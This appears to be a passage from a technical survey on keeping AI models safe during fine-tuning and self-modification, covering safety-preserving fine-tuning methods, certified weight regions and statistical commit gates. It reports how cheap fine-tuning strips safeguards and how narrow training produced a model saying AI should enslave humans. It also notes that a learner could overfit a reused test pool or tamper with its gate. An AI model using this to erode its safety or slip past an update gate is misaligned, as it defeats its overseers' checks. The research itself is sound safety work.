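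To enforce this, they find the directions that the recorded vectors hardly use. These are the eigenvectors of $XX^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues fall below a small threshold. With those eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, the projection is

$$\Pi=\hat U\hat U^{\top},\qquad \Delta W\leftarrow\Delta W\,\Pi,$$

and the layer then responds almost as before, since $(W+\Delta W\Pi)X\approx WX$. For example, if the layer takes in two numbers and harmful prompts only ever use the first, the projection deletes the first column of every weight change and leaves the second column free.

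Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, work on gradients instead. They estimate the gradient $s$ that would preserve safety and remove from the task gradient $g$ whatever conflicts with it. With a single safety direction, the correction applies when $g\cdot s<0$ and amounts to

$$g\leftarrow g-\frac{g\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s.$$

Researchers found that the safety gradients lie in a few directions, which often oppose those of the task gradients, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction.

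Researchers disagree about how separate these directions are. Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ponkshe and colleagues titled *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. Both findings could be right if safety depends on a few directions that ordinary tasks also need. In that case, a projection would protect safety but hinder some learning.

A projection sets a write budget of zero in some directions and leaves changes in the others unlimited, so it still needs a limit on size. Peng and colleagues measured how often a classifier flagged replies to new malicious prompts as unsafe. As they raised the learning rate, the unsafe share rose from about 35% to 68% even with their method, which combined the projection with a second constraint. With plain fine-tuning, it rose from 53% to 80%.

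### Do small changes keep behaviour close?

There is good evidence that a model's safety can fail abruptly. ShengYun Peng and colleagues (2024) studied how safety changes as a model's weights move away from their original values. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and describes the result as a "safety basin". The model keeps refusing harmful requests until its weights reach the edge of the basin, where its refusals collapse almost at once.

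A cap on distance would work if the owner knew how far the edge of the basin was. The usual test, a score called VISAGE, moves the weights in random directions and averages how far below 100% the rate of successful attacks stays. But in a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular harmful direction, so the basin can look wide in a hundred random directions and still have an edge close in the direction that training takes.

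Bach and colleagues also tested how much the choice of examples matters. From 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, they made three selections of 3,000 and fine-tuned each model separately on each one. One selection contained the examples with the longest gradients, one was random, and one contained examples with gradients of about median length. The rest of the training was the same.

| Model and examples | VISAGE score | Successful attacks | KL from original |
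|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before training | 78.5 | 2.1% | – |
| Longest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 0.25 |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 0.23 |
| Median gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 67.7 | 3.2% | – |
| Longest gradients | 48.9 | 15.1% | 0.14 |
| Random | 52.8 | 9.8% | 0.11 |
| Median gradients | 59.3 | 4.9% | 0.06 |

The three runs on each model had the same learning rate and number of examples, so they had the same cumulative step size. A budget on the number of examples or the cumulative step size would have treated them alike, yet the most damaging run left the model about three times as easy to attack as the mildest. Bach and colleagues also found that clipping long gradients was not enough, but leaving out the examples that produced them helped. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that learned four tasks in a row, leaving them out cut the share of attacks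 that succeeded from 16.6% to 6.0%.

KL divergence does better, but a single limit wouldn't suit both models. Within each model, higher divergence went with more successful attacks, but this didn't hold when comparing one model with the other. A cap of 0.15 would have accepted the Llama model that failed 15.1% of the time and rejected the Qwen model that failed 5.8% of the time. An owner would have to calibrate the cap for each model by testing safety directly, and could then use those tests instead of the cap to decide which changes to accept.

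A model can lose its safety gradually. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models for up to twenty passes over different datasets and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include those for plain fine-tuning and for DeepAlign, the most effective of four existing defences they tested. DeepAlign mixes in safety examples and guards the opening words of the model's answers.

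| Training data and method | Start | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Harmful answers, DeepAlign | 1.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |
| Mathematics, plain | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Mathematics, DeepAlign | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Database code, plain | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Database code, DeepAlign | 1.5% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

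Training on harmless data gradually eroded safety, and the defence slowed the erosion without stopping it. A cap on the change in each pass would let the erosion continue for as long as training did, whereas a cap on the total change would at least end it. But the amount of training is a bad measure of total change. Five passes over the harmful dataset, which had only 100 pairs, used 500 examples. Twenty passes over the mathematics problems used about 149,000 examples and did far less damage. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work that broke GPT-3.5's safeguards with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20.

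Narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same kind of spread with a single low-rank adapter of rank 1. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. At rank 1, a change to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The result shows that a cap on the number of adjustable weights, or on the range of topics in the training data, may fail to confine the effects. It doesn't prove that moving the weights a short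 distance is dangerous, because a rank-1 change can still move them a long way.

### Changes that a weight limit misses

Peng and colleagues offer a reason why limits on weights fall short. A layer takes in a vector $h$ of activations, the numbers that earlier layers pass on, and computes $y=f(Wh)$. For small changes, its output moves by about

$$\Delta y\approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot(W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0),$$

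where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the subscript 0 marks the original values. The term with $\Delta W$ comes from the layer's own new weights. The term with $\Delta h$ comes from a changed input passing through the old weights, and a limit on $\Delta W$ has no effect on it. They conclude that weight limits alone can't preserve safety. Limits on activations alone can't either, because they apply only to the prompts in the reference set.

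The argument is weaker than it looks because it considers one layer at a time. If the prompt stays the same, a layer's input can change only if weights in earlier layers change. Small enough changes in every layer therefore keep the activations close to their original values. But in a deep network the changes have to be very small, because a disturbance can grow as it passes through the layers. If each of thirty layers enlarges a disturbance by 20%, it will be more than 200 times as large after the last layer as it was before the first.

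The argument is stronger against projections, because the matrix $\Pi$ depends on the vectors that the original model produced. If any unprotected weights earlier in the network change, the same harmful prompt gives the layer a different input vector $X'$, and $\Delta W\Pi X'$ is no longer guaranteed to be zero.

Peng and colleagues therefore combine the projection with a limit on activations. They train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, and look for the features involved in refusals. During fine-tuning they add a penalty whenever those features move away from their original values on a set of harmful prompts. With $z$ for the features of one prompt and $B$ for the number of prompts in a batch, the training loss becomes

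$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\|z_b^{\text{current}}-z_b^{\text{original}}\|^2.$$

The experiments covered four models with seven to nine billion weights and three harmless tasks. After plain fine-tuning, the classifier flagged between 42% and 66% of the replies to malicious prompts as unsafe, depending on the model. With both constraints, the share was 10% or 11% for three models and 24% for Mistral-7B, and accuracy on the tasks stayed within one percentage point. With the best rival method for each model, the share was between 18% and 34%. When half of Llama-2's training examples were harmful, the share was 31% with both constraints and 82% with plain fine-tuning.

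The projection alone also beat most of the rival methods, so a limit on weights can help even if it isn't sufficient. Adding the activation penalty gave the best results on all four models, but it is still a penalty rather than a hard limit. The test used explicit harmful requests and doesn't show how well the method would work against cleverer attacks or in much larger models. The method also needs full access to the weights and activations, so a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service can't use it.

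Another reply is to treat every cap as a first filter and test the model's behaviour before the update takes effect. Zou and Donz propose a procedure with eight checks, one of which includes limits on KL divergence and on the norm of the change. Others include a set of warning prompts and a test of whether the scoring is reliable. Zou and Donz present the design as untested, and its behavioural checks, like other such tests, cover only the prompts in the set.

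### Certifying a region of weights

A certificate can cover every setting of the weights in a region, including settings that nobody has tried. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a connected region $T$ around the current weights such that

$$\mathbb E[\phi(\theta',x,y)]\leq\delta\quad\text{for every }\theta'\text{ in }T.$$

The function $\phi$ scores how badly a model with weights $\theta'$ does on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$. If $\phi$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $\delta$ is the highest acceptable error rate. No such region exists unless the current model meets this standard.

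Once the region exists, the learner may train on any data with any method, as long as its weights end up inside. The regions in these experiments are boxes, which set a minimum and maximum value for each weight. If training takes a weight outside its range, the software sets it to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new training data, so it holds even if the data are malicious.

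A box contains infinitely many weight settings, which can't be tested one by one, but interval arithmetic can check them all together. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and multiplies an input of 2, the result lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Carrying such ranges through the whole network gives a range for each output that holds for every setting in the box. If the correct answer still scores highest in the worst case, every model in the box answers that input correctly. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

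To find a large box, a program adjusts the edges to maximise

$$|T|+\lambda\left(\delta-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_{\text{worst}}(T,x_i,y_i)\right),$$

where $|T|$ is the size of the box and $\phi_{\text{worst}}$ is the worst score that interval arithmetic allows on case $i$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average worst score exceeds $\delta$, which makes violations more costly. The search uses a smooth stand-in for accuracy, so a final calculation checks the finished box against accuracy itself.

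The certificate also needs a correction for the limited number of test cases. With $N$ independent cases and a permitted failure probability $p$, the worst-case error rate on those cases must be at most

$$\delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the correction is about 0.039, so every model in the box must score at least 93.9% on those cases to guarantee 90% accuracy in general. As with the validation data in the Two-Gate rule, the test cases should not be used to shape the box.

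A larger box of allowed weight values doesn't always leave more room to learn the next task. In one experiment by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the program enlarged the box for 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that left the most room appeared early. Later growth apparently went to weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that mattered most stayed almost fixed. In a test on handwritten digits, a model confined to a box found this way reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used some examples from that task to decide which weights needed room, accuracy rose to 73% on average, with large differences between runs.

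This method works best when the owner already knows what the learner will need to learn. The range of allowed weights also shrinks over time, because each new task gets its own box and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap to keep the earlier guarantees. Keeping some data from old tasks helps, since the program can then compute one box for all of them together.

The method has worked on modest problems. For handwritten digits, the network had two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For photographs, the researchers trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then updated only its last layer. For text, they trained a single linear layer on top of frozen embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) from models by OpenAI and others. They certified a hate-speech classifier's accuracy on its original dataset and then updated it on five others. The box guaranteed a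 useful minimum accuracy on the original data, though it sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data. None of these experiments certified an update to all the weights of a language model.

Depth is the main obstacle. Interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If $h$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, then $h-h$ is zero, but subtracting the ranges gives $-0.4$ to $0.4$. This overestimate grows as a network gets deeper and wider. To keep the worst case acceptable, the program has to make the ranges for the early layers very narrow, and in a deep enough network those layers hardly change.

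Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a model with a certified box, so that customers could fine-tune it without losing its alignment. That would require a score $\phi$ that measures alignment, and the certificate would cover only what $\phi$ measures, on cases like those in the test. A box that guarantees accuracy on hate speech guarantees nothing about dangerous advice. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a certificate for the quality of the model's code would not have covered its answers about enslaving humans.

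## How does a two-step commit rule work?

Under a two-step commit rule, a learning system keeps its current version until a gate confirms the proposed one. The gate can require a mathematical proof that the change is useful, as in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003. Learning systems can almost never supply such a proof, so the Statistical Gödel Machine uses statistical evidence instead and limits the total risk of error. Enforcing that limit requires extra test cases and causes the system to miss some real improvements.

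### Two-phase commit in databases

Suppose a bank moves £100 between two accounts stored on different machines. If only one machine makes its change, £100 is either lost or created. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the classic solution, in which a coordinator first asks every machine to prepare. A machine that can make its change saves what it needs to permanent storage and replies that it is prepared. From then on, it can't cancel the change by itself. Once every machine has replied that it is prepared, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells them all to commit. If a reply doesn't arrive in time, it tells them all to abort.

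The coordinator is the weak point. If it fails after every machine has reported that it is prepared, the machines can't determine whether the transfer went through, and they have to wait until someone repairs the coordinator. Gray and Lamport address this by using several coordinators, a majority of which must be working.

A learner needs the same all-or-nothing guarantee when one write affects several parts. If the office assistant gets a new calendar tool and new instructions for using it, it should get both or neither. But a database machine that replies "prepared" guarantees only that it can make the change, not that the transfer is a good idea. Under a learner's commit rule, the gate must also determine whether the candidate is better than the incumbent. A broken gate also does less harm than a broken coordinator, because the incumbent can keep working in the meantime.

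### Waiting for a proof

The strictest gate would accept only changes that someone has proved to be useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a learner with such a gate built in. One part of its program deals with the world and another part searches for proofs. The searcher writes a candidate program and looks for a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the candidate now}) > u(\text{keep the present program and go on searching}),$$

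where $u$ is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, after subtracting the cost of computing. If the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may rewrite any of the software, including the searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes every alternative that the searcher might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for something better. Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal in this sense. This optimality is relative to the machine's axioms, which have to describe its hardware, starting program, rewards and environment. If an axiom about the environment is false, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite.

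Some proofs of this kind are easy. Making part of the proof searcher twice as fast may be worth the moment it takes to install the change, whatever the machine's exact expected reward. It is harder to prove that the office assistant should add the instruction "keep replies short". That proof would need axioms about how its owner and her colleagues react to short replies, and about how a language model with billions of weights responds to the new line. Wu and colleagues point out that the practical difficulty is obtaining the model of the world and then the proof. Uncertainty isn't the obstacle, because the axioms may include probabilities.

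The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs, giving shorter ones more. If programs use 10 possible instructions and the one that writes the needed proof is 20 instructions long, that program gets only about one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. Schmidhuber proves that the search time has the best possible order of growth, but that result ignores constant factors such as this one. Even with unlimited time, the machine must pass up some improvements, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

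Schmidhuber answers that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, humans can't do much either. This is unconvincing, because people often adopt changes on good evidence without proof.

### Confirming a change with fresh evidence

Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. Their gate tests whether the candidate scores better than the incumbent on a stated measure, such as the share of tasks done correctly, and allows a small chance of error. This is a much weaker claim than the one Schmidhuber's machine has to prove, because it doesn't cover the learner's whole future. An accepted change could still lead to a dead end.

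The office assistant's owner could run the procedure like this:

1. **Propose and screen.** The assistant drafts as many edits as it likes and tries them on practice tasks. It drops the weak ones.
2. **Freeze.** The gate fixes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule, the way of drawing test cases and the test itself.
3. **Reserve.** The gate gives the attempt a number $k$ and sets aside a share $\alpha_k$ of the error budget in a permanent record, before anyone sees a result.
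4. **Collect fresh evidence.** Both versions do the same new tasks, which played no part in choosing the candidate.
5. **Decide.** If the evidence passes the test at level $\alpha_k$, and the two versions are still the ones that the gate froze, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise nothing changes.
6. **Record.** The gate logs the result and the share spent, even if the attempt failed or broke off halfway. The assistant starts its next proposals from whichever version is now in force.

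Screening and confirmation need different data, because the best practice score is probably partly luck. The record of attempts must be permanent so that a crash in the middle of a test doesn't reset the count to attempt 1 and give the assistant an extra, uncounted attempt. The guarantee also depends on the gate being protected from tampering.

The evidence needed to approve a change depends on the kind of change. For a finished model, the gate can compare the old and new versions on fresh cases. For a new way of training, such as a lower learning rate in all future runs, it has to compare fresh training runs. The result of a run depends partly on random choices made during training, so one model passing a test doesn't show that the next model trained the same way would pass.

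### Why the total risk stays below the limit

Let $U(s)$ be the expected score of version $s$ on a fixed mix of tasks, with each score between 0 and 1. At attempt $k$, the incumbent is $s_k$, the candidate is $c_k$, and the candidate's true gain is $\mu_k=U(c_k)-U(s_k)$. Let $H_k$ be the event that the candidate is no better than the incumbent ($\mu_k\leq 0$), and let $A_k$ be the event that the gate accepts it. A false commit happens when both events occur.

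The theorem has two conditions. First, if the candidate in attempt $k$ is not an improvement, its chance of passing must be at most $\alpha_k$, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Second, the $\alpha_k$ values for all attempts must add up to no more than the error budget $\delta$. If both conditions hold, the chance of even one false commit over the learner's whole life is at most $\delta$.

The proof uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

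$$P\Big(\bigcup_{k\geq1}(H_k\cap A_k)\Big)\leq\sum_{k\geq1}P(H_k\cap A_k)\leq\sum_{k\geq1}\alpha_k\leq\delta.$$

The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent, so the candidates may depend on one another. The assistant can study every past success and failure and base its next edit on whatever seemed to pass the gate. This gives it no advantage as long as the new test cases are fresh and it can't influence which ones come up.

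If $U$ stays the same throughout, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every accepted change is a real improvement, so the incumbent's true score never falls. The rule doesn't guarantee that the learner will improve, because a gate that rejects every change also satisfies the theorem.

The true score may still fall if the mix of tasks changes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' rule and adds a correction for edits that change the tasks on which the agent is judged. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover the whole arrangement, which it describes as an empirical construct that nobody has proved safe.

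A gate that required only that a change be "no worse" would also lose the guarantee. Schmidhuber allows a version of his machine that switches whenever it can prove the change will do no harm. But a finite sample can't prove that two scores are exactly equal, so a statistical test of "no worse" has to allow a small drop each time, as the lenient rule in *Before the Next Rollout* does.

### How the required evidence grows

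Suppose the owner accepts a 5% lifetime risk, so $\delta=0.05$, and uses the schedule

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

The first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$, all but the first and last terms cancel in the sum. After $K$ attempts the assistant has used $\delta\left(1-\frac{1}{K+1}\right)$, which never reaches 0.05.

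If each task is simply right or wrong, the gate can use an exact test of wins and losses, much like the one in *SAGE*. The gate ignores ties, counts a win when only the candidate is right, and accepts the candidate if the probability of at least that many wins under a fair coin is at most $\alpha_k$. For eight wins and no losses, this probability is about 0.0039, which passes on any of the first three attempts but fails on the fourth, where the limit is 0.0025.

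That test has to fix the number of tasks in advance, because a gate that kept adding tasks until the result looked good would accept too many worthless candidates. Another test avoids this problem by betting. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fixed fraction of it on the candidate in every comparison. If the fraction is one half, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. When the candidate is no better, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most an $\alpha$ chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. The gate can therefore check its wealth after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

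| Attempt | Share of error budget | Wins needed with no losses (exact test) | Wealth needed (betting) | Cases for a 90% chance of accepting a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 6 | 40 | 2,364 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 7 | 120 | 2,746 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 12 | 2,200 | 3,684 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 18 | 202,000 | 5,025 |

The last column uses a formula that Wu and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray by luck. For a true gain $\mu$ and a permitted chance $\beta$ of missing it, the number of cases

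$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

is enough. The formula is cautious, since it must hold for any pattern of scores, and a better test often needs fewer cases.

The required evidence grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha_k$, so the hundredth attempt needs about twice as many cases as the first. The size of the gain matters far more. Halving it to five points quadruples every number in the last column. A learner that has already made its big improvements therefore needs many more cases to test small ones, and most of that increase would occur even without an error budget.

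### Ways to divide the error budget

Statisticians call this kind of division alpha-spending and use it in medical trials. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) credits the method to Foster and Stine in 2008 and notes that it works however the tests depend on one another, though it is generally conservative. Any schedule is valid if its shares are set before the evidence comes in and add up to no more than $\delta$. The four schedules below use $\delta=0.05$. The first two allow at most 40 attempts, and the other two have no limit.

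| Schedule | Attempt 1 | Attempt 10 | Attempt 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, $\delta/40$ | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| Harmonic, $\delta/(kH_{40})$ with $H_{40}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{40}$ | 0.0117 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |
| $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ | 0.025 | 0.00045 | 0.00003 |
| Inverse square, $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$ | 0.030 | 0.00030 | 0.00002 |

Equal shares require a known maximum number of attempts. A decreasing schedule doesn't, but it leaves little for later attempts. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026), which concerns medical trials that test many treatments over time, finds such a schedule's overall power unconvincing for this reason. With a maximum of 40 attempts, equal shares are larger than $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ from the sixth attempt on. An owner who expects the best ideas to come early should prefer a decreasing schedule. One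 who knows that the learner will make 40 attempts, but not which will be good, might as well divide the budget equally.

The learner can save some of its budget by numbering only the attempts that reach confirmation, so that edits dropped at screening use none of it. An earlier version of Wu and colleagues' paper called this Confirm-Triggered Harmonic Spending and presented it as a key innovation. The current version treats it as ordinary spending, counted by the tests actually run, and claims no general advantage for it.

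A better schedule can also give credit for success. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) describes one that is never stricter than plain alpha-spending and sometimes more lenient. In an extreme case, every test uses the full 5% as long as all earlier tests have passed, and the first failure ends the series. This is safe because the first worthless candidate has at most a 5% chance of getting through, and if it fails there are no more tests. Stopping at the first failure would rarely suit a learner, but the example shows that accepted improvements needn't use up the budget.

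### What the gate prevented and what it cost

Wu and colleagues first tested the rule on a problem where they could calculate the right answer to every decision. The learner estimated the areas under 36 curves by splitting each area into intervals. It started with 16 intervals and could choose from a list of seven options, ranging from 8 to 64. Its score was the share of areas it estimated to within a set tolerance. In each of 40 rounds, it considered a random move of one or two places up or down the list.

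Under screening alone, the learner adopted a change whenever it did better on eight sampled problems. With the looser of two tolerances, 76.5% of 2,000 runs contained at least one false commit, and in all of those runs at least one change made the learner worse. With a confirmation test and an error budget of 0.05, no run contained a false commit, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. The two-step rule used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone.

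A simpler gate, which confirmed each candidate at the 5% level without an overall error budget, also made no false commits and used fewer evaluations than the full rule. The 5% limit on each test is a worst case, and candidates that are clearly worse than the incumbent almost never pass. The experiment is therefore good evidence for checking a promising candidate on fresh data, but it provides no evidence for dividing an error budget across the run.

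The researchers then simulated candidates directly. In the simplest version, each candidate had a 25% chance of a large gain, a 20% chance of a gain of 0.05, a 30% chance of no effect and a 25% chance of doing harm. Each observation was a win (+1) or a loss (−1), so a gain of 0.10 means winning 55% of comparisons. A candidate that passed a screen of four observations went on to a betting test with at most 512 more observations. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

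| Size of the large gains | Gate | Runs with a false commit | Real improvements accepted per run | Final utility | Observations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Error budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Error budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 | 6,737 |

The error budget reduced the learner's final utility by about 4% when large gains were available and by three quarters when the best gains were 0.10. Each of the latter runs included about eighteen real improvements, but the full rule accepted only about one for every three runs.

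The benefit was smaller than it appears from the drop from 3.95% to 0.15%. In the first setting, the simpler gate made false commits in 79 runs, but only one of those runs included a harmful change. In the other 78, every false commit was a change with no effect. The error budget therefore mostly kept the learner from adopting useless edits. Such edits can still matter because they make an instruction file longer and harder to check, but few owners would give up three quarters of the improvement to avoid them.

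Part of the loss came from the test rather than the budget. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance that the test would accept a gain of 0.10 that had reached confirmation, and compared it with the best chance any valid test could achieve with 512 observations.

| Error level | Betting test used | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Budget, attempt 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
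| Budget, attempt 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Budget, attempt 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Budget, attempt 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The betting test always staked a fifth of its wealth. At that stake, wealth grows steadily only if the gain is above about 0.1007, so a candidate with a gain of 0.10 needs luck to pass. With a mixture of six stakes, some of them much smaller, the candidate's chance of passing at the tenth attempt was even lower, at 1.7%. But by then no test could have done well with 512 observations. The owner would have to collect more evidence, accept more risk or lose most of the small improvements.

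### Is a limit on each test enough?

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that a gate should control the risk of each decision, without an overall budget. It uses the same kind of betting test, always at the 5% level, to approve edits to the prompts of small language models. In one experiment, the prompt started with a planted instruction that ruined the model's arithmetic, and removing it was the only big improvement available. A lenient gate, which accepted any rise in the score on 40 reused problems, made about three commits per run, of which 30% to 42% were false, depending on the model. The betting gate committed only the removal of the planted instruction. In another experiment, where no real improvement was available, the lenient gate still made 13 to 21 commits per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The betting gate accepted almost no edits.

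ZayxShawn also tried a correction across rounds and found it so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. Wu and colleagues' schedule is a different method and would probably have kept the planted improvement. Removing the bad instruction raised one model's accuracy by 57 points, or about 22 more problems out of 40. If the candidate won 22 problems and lost none, its wealth would reach about 7,500, enough to pass on any of the first eighteen attempts. ZayxShawn also objected that alpha-spending requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which is true of equal shares but not of a schedule such as $\delta/[k(k+1)]$.

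The evidence for *PACE* is thin, with five runs per setting and models of at most three billion weights. The gate also reuses the same 40 problems in every round, and ZayxShawn doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole run. A 5% limit on each test allows up to 50 false commits among 1,000 worthless candidates. That may be acceptable for a prompt that the owner can restore in a minute, especially if most of the false commits do nothing. An overall budget makes more sense when one bad change could do lasting damage.

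### A trial on a real model

Wu and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. The first candidate passed an exact test of wins and losses and became the incumbent. The learner then trained a second candidate from this new incumbent, but the gate rejected it. The researchers had set a limit of two attempts in advance.

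The run shows that the software can carry out the steps in order and continue from the version it adopted. Two attempts are too few to show how often the gate makes mistakes, or whether it would let a learner improve over months.

The evidence was also fresh only in a limited sense, because the gate drew its test images at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. This is valid even if images repeat, as long as the gate draws them after freezing the candidate. But passing the test only certifies a better score on that pool. A learner that gets feedback from the same pool many times could overfit to it and still pass valid tests.

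The current version of the paper no longer counts several earlier results as certified improvements. In one, a smaller batch size raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, from 85.5% to 87.85% over 25 pairs of training runs. The earlier version reported that the gate had accepted this change, but in the current one the lower bounds on the gain are far below zero. In another, a program learning to land a simulated spacecraft improved its average reward from about −480 to 34. According to the current version, the plotted bounds don't certify this improvement either.

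The CIFAR-10 gain was almost certainly real, since the results varied by less than one point from run to run. But the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on how much the results vary. With 25 pairs of training runs and a 10% error level, the margin is about 43 percentage points. Certifying a gain of 2.35 points would require about 8,300 pairs.

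## Can a gate admit improvements forever at bounded risk?

A gate can keep admitting improvements forever at a bounded total risk, but if its test is imperfect, the test must become stricter over time, which makes it reject more good changes. The gate can avoid losing those changes by collecting more evidence as attempts accumulate, or by accepting only changes proved safe. However, smaller improvements require more evidence, and for language models the available proofs cover only very small changes to the weights.

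### Two demands on the gate

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, states the conflict as two demands. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$th candidate if that candidate is unsafe, and $T_n$ the chance that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. The owner wants

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n=\infty.$$

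The first sum limits the average number of harmful changes that the gate ever accepts. If this sum is at most 0.05, the chance of accepting any harmful change is at most 5%, by the same union bound that supports Wu and colleagues' error budget. A gate that rejects everything also meets this condition, so the second sum must be infinite to rule that gate out. If the second sum were finite, the learner would almost certainly accept only finitely many safe changes and then stay the same forever.

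Both sums count accepted changes, but a safe change may not be useful. An assistant that keeps switching between two harmless date formats could satisfy the second demand without getting any better. The mathematics also works if $T_n$ refers to real improvements and $\delta_n$ to everything else, which is closer to what a learner's owner wants.

### Why overlapping evidence ties them together

The gate decides on the basis of some evidence $x$, such as a set of test scores. Let $P^+$ be the distribution of this evidence for safe candidates and $P^-$ its distribution for unsafe ones. Suppose they overlap, so that any result a safe candidate can produce might also come from an unsafe one. Let $\ell(x)$ be the number of times likelier the result $x$ is from a safe candidate than from an unsafe one. If the gate accepts whenever $x$ falls in a set $A$, then

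$$\delta=\int_A dP^-\qquad\text{and}\qquad T=\int_A \ell\,dP^-.$$

Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, separates $\ell$ from the size of $A$. For any $\alpha>1$ it gives

$$T\leq C\,\delta^{\beta},\qquad \beta=1-\frac1\alpha,\qquad C=\left(\int\ell^{\alpha}\,dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on how well the evidence separates safe from unsafe candidates, but not on the gate's threshold, so $T$ must approach zero as $\delta$ does. For example, suppose the evidence is a single score, and the scores of safe and unsafe candidates form two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With $\alpha=3$, the bound is $T\leq 2.72\,\delta^{2/3}$. A gate that accepts one in a million unsafe candidates can accept at most about one in 3,700 safe candidates.

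Suppose the permitted risk follows a power law, $\delta_n=c/n^p$ with $p>1$, so that the total risk is finite. Then $T_n$ is at most $Cc^{\beta}/n^{p\beta}$. The sum of these bounds is finite if $p\beta>1$, so it is enough for $C$ to be finite at some $\alpha$ above $p/(p-1)$. For $p=2$, choosing $\alpha=3$ makes $T_n$ fall at least as fast as $1/n^{4/3}$, so the expected number of safe changes the gate ever accepts is finite.

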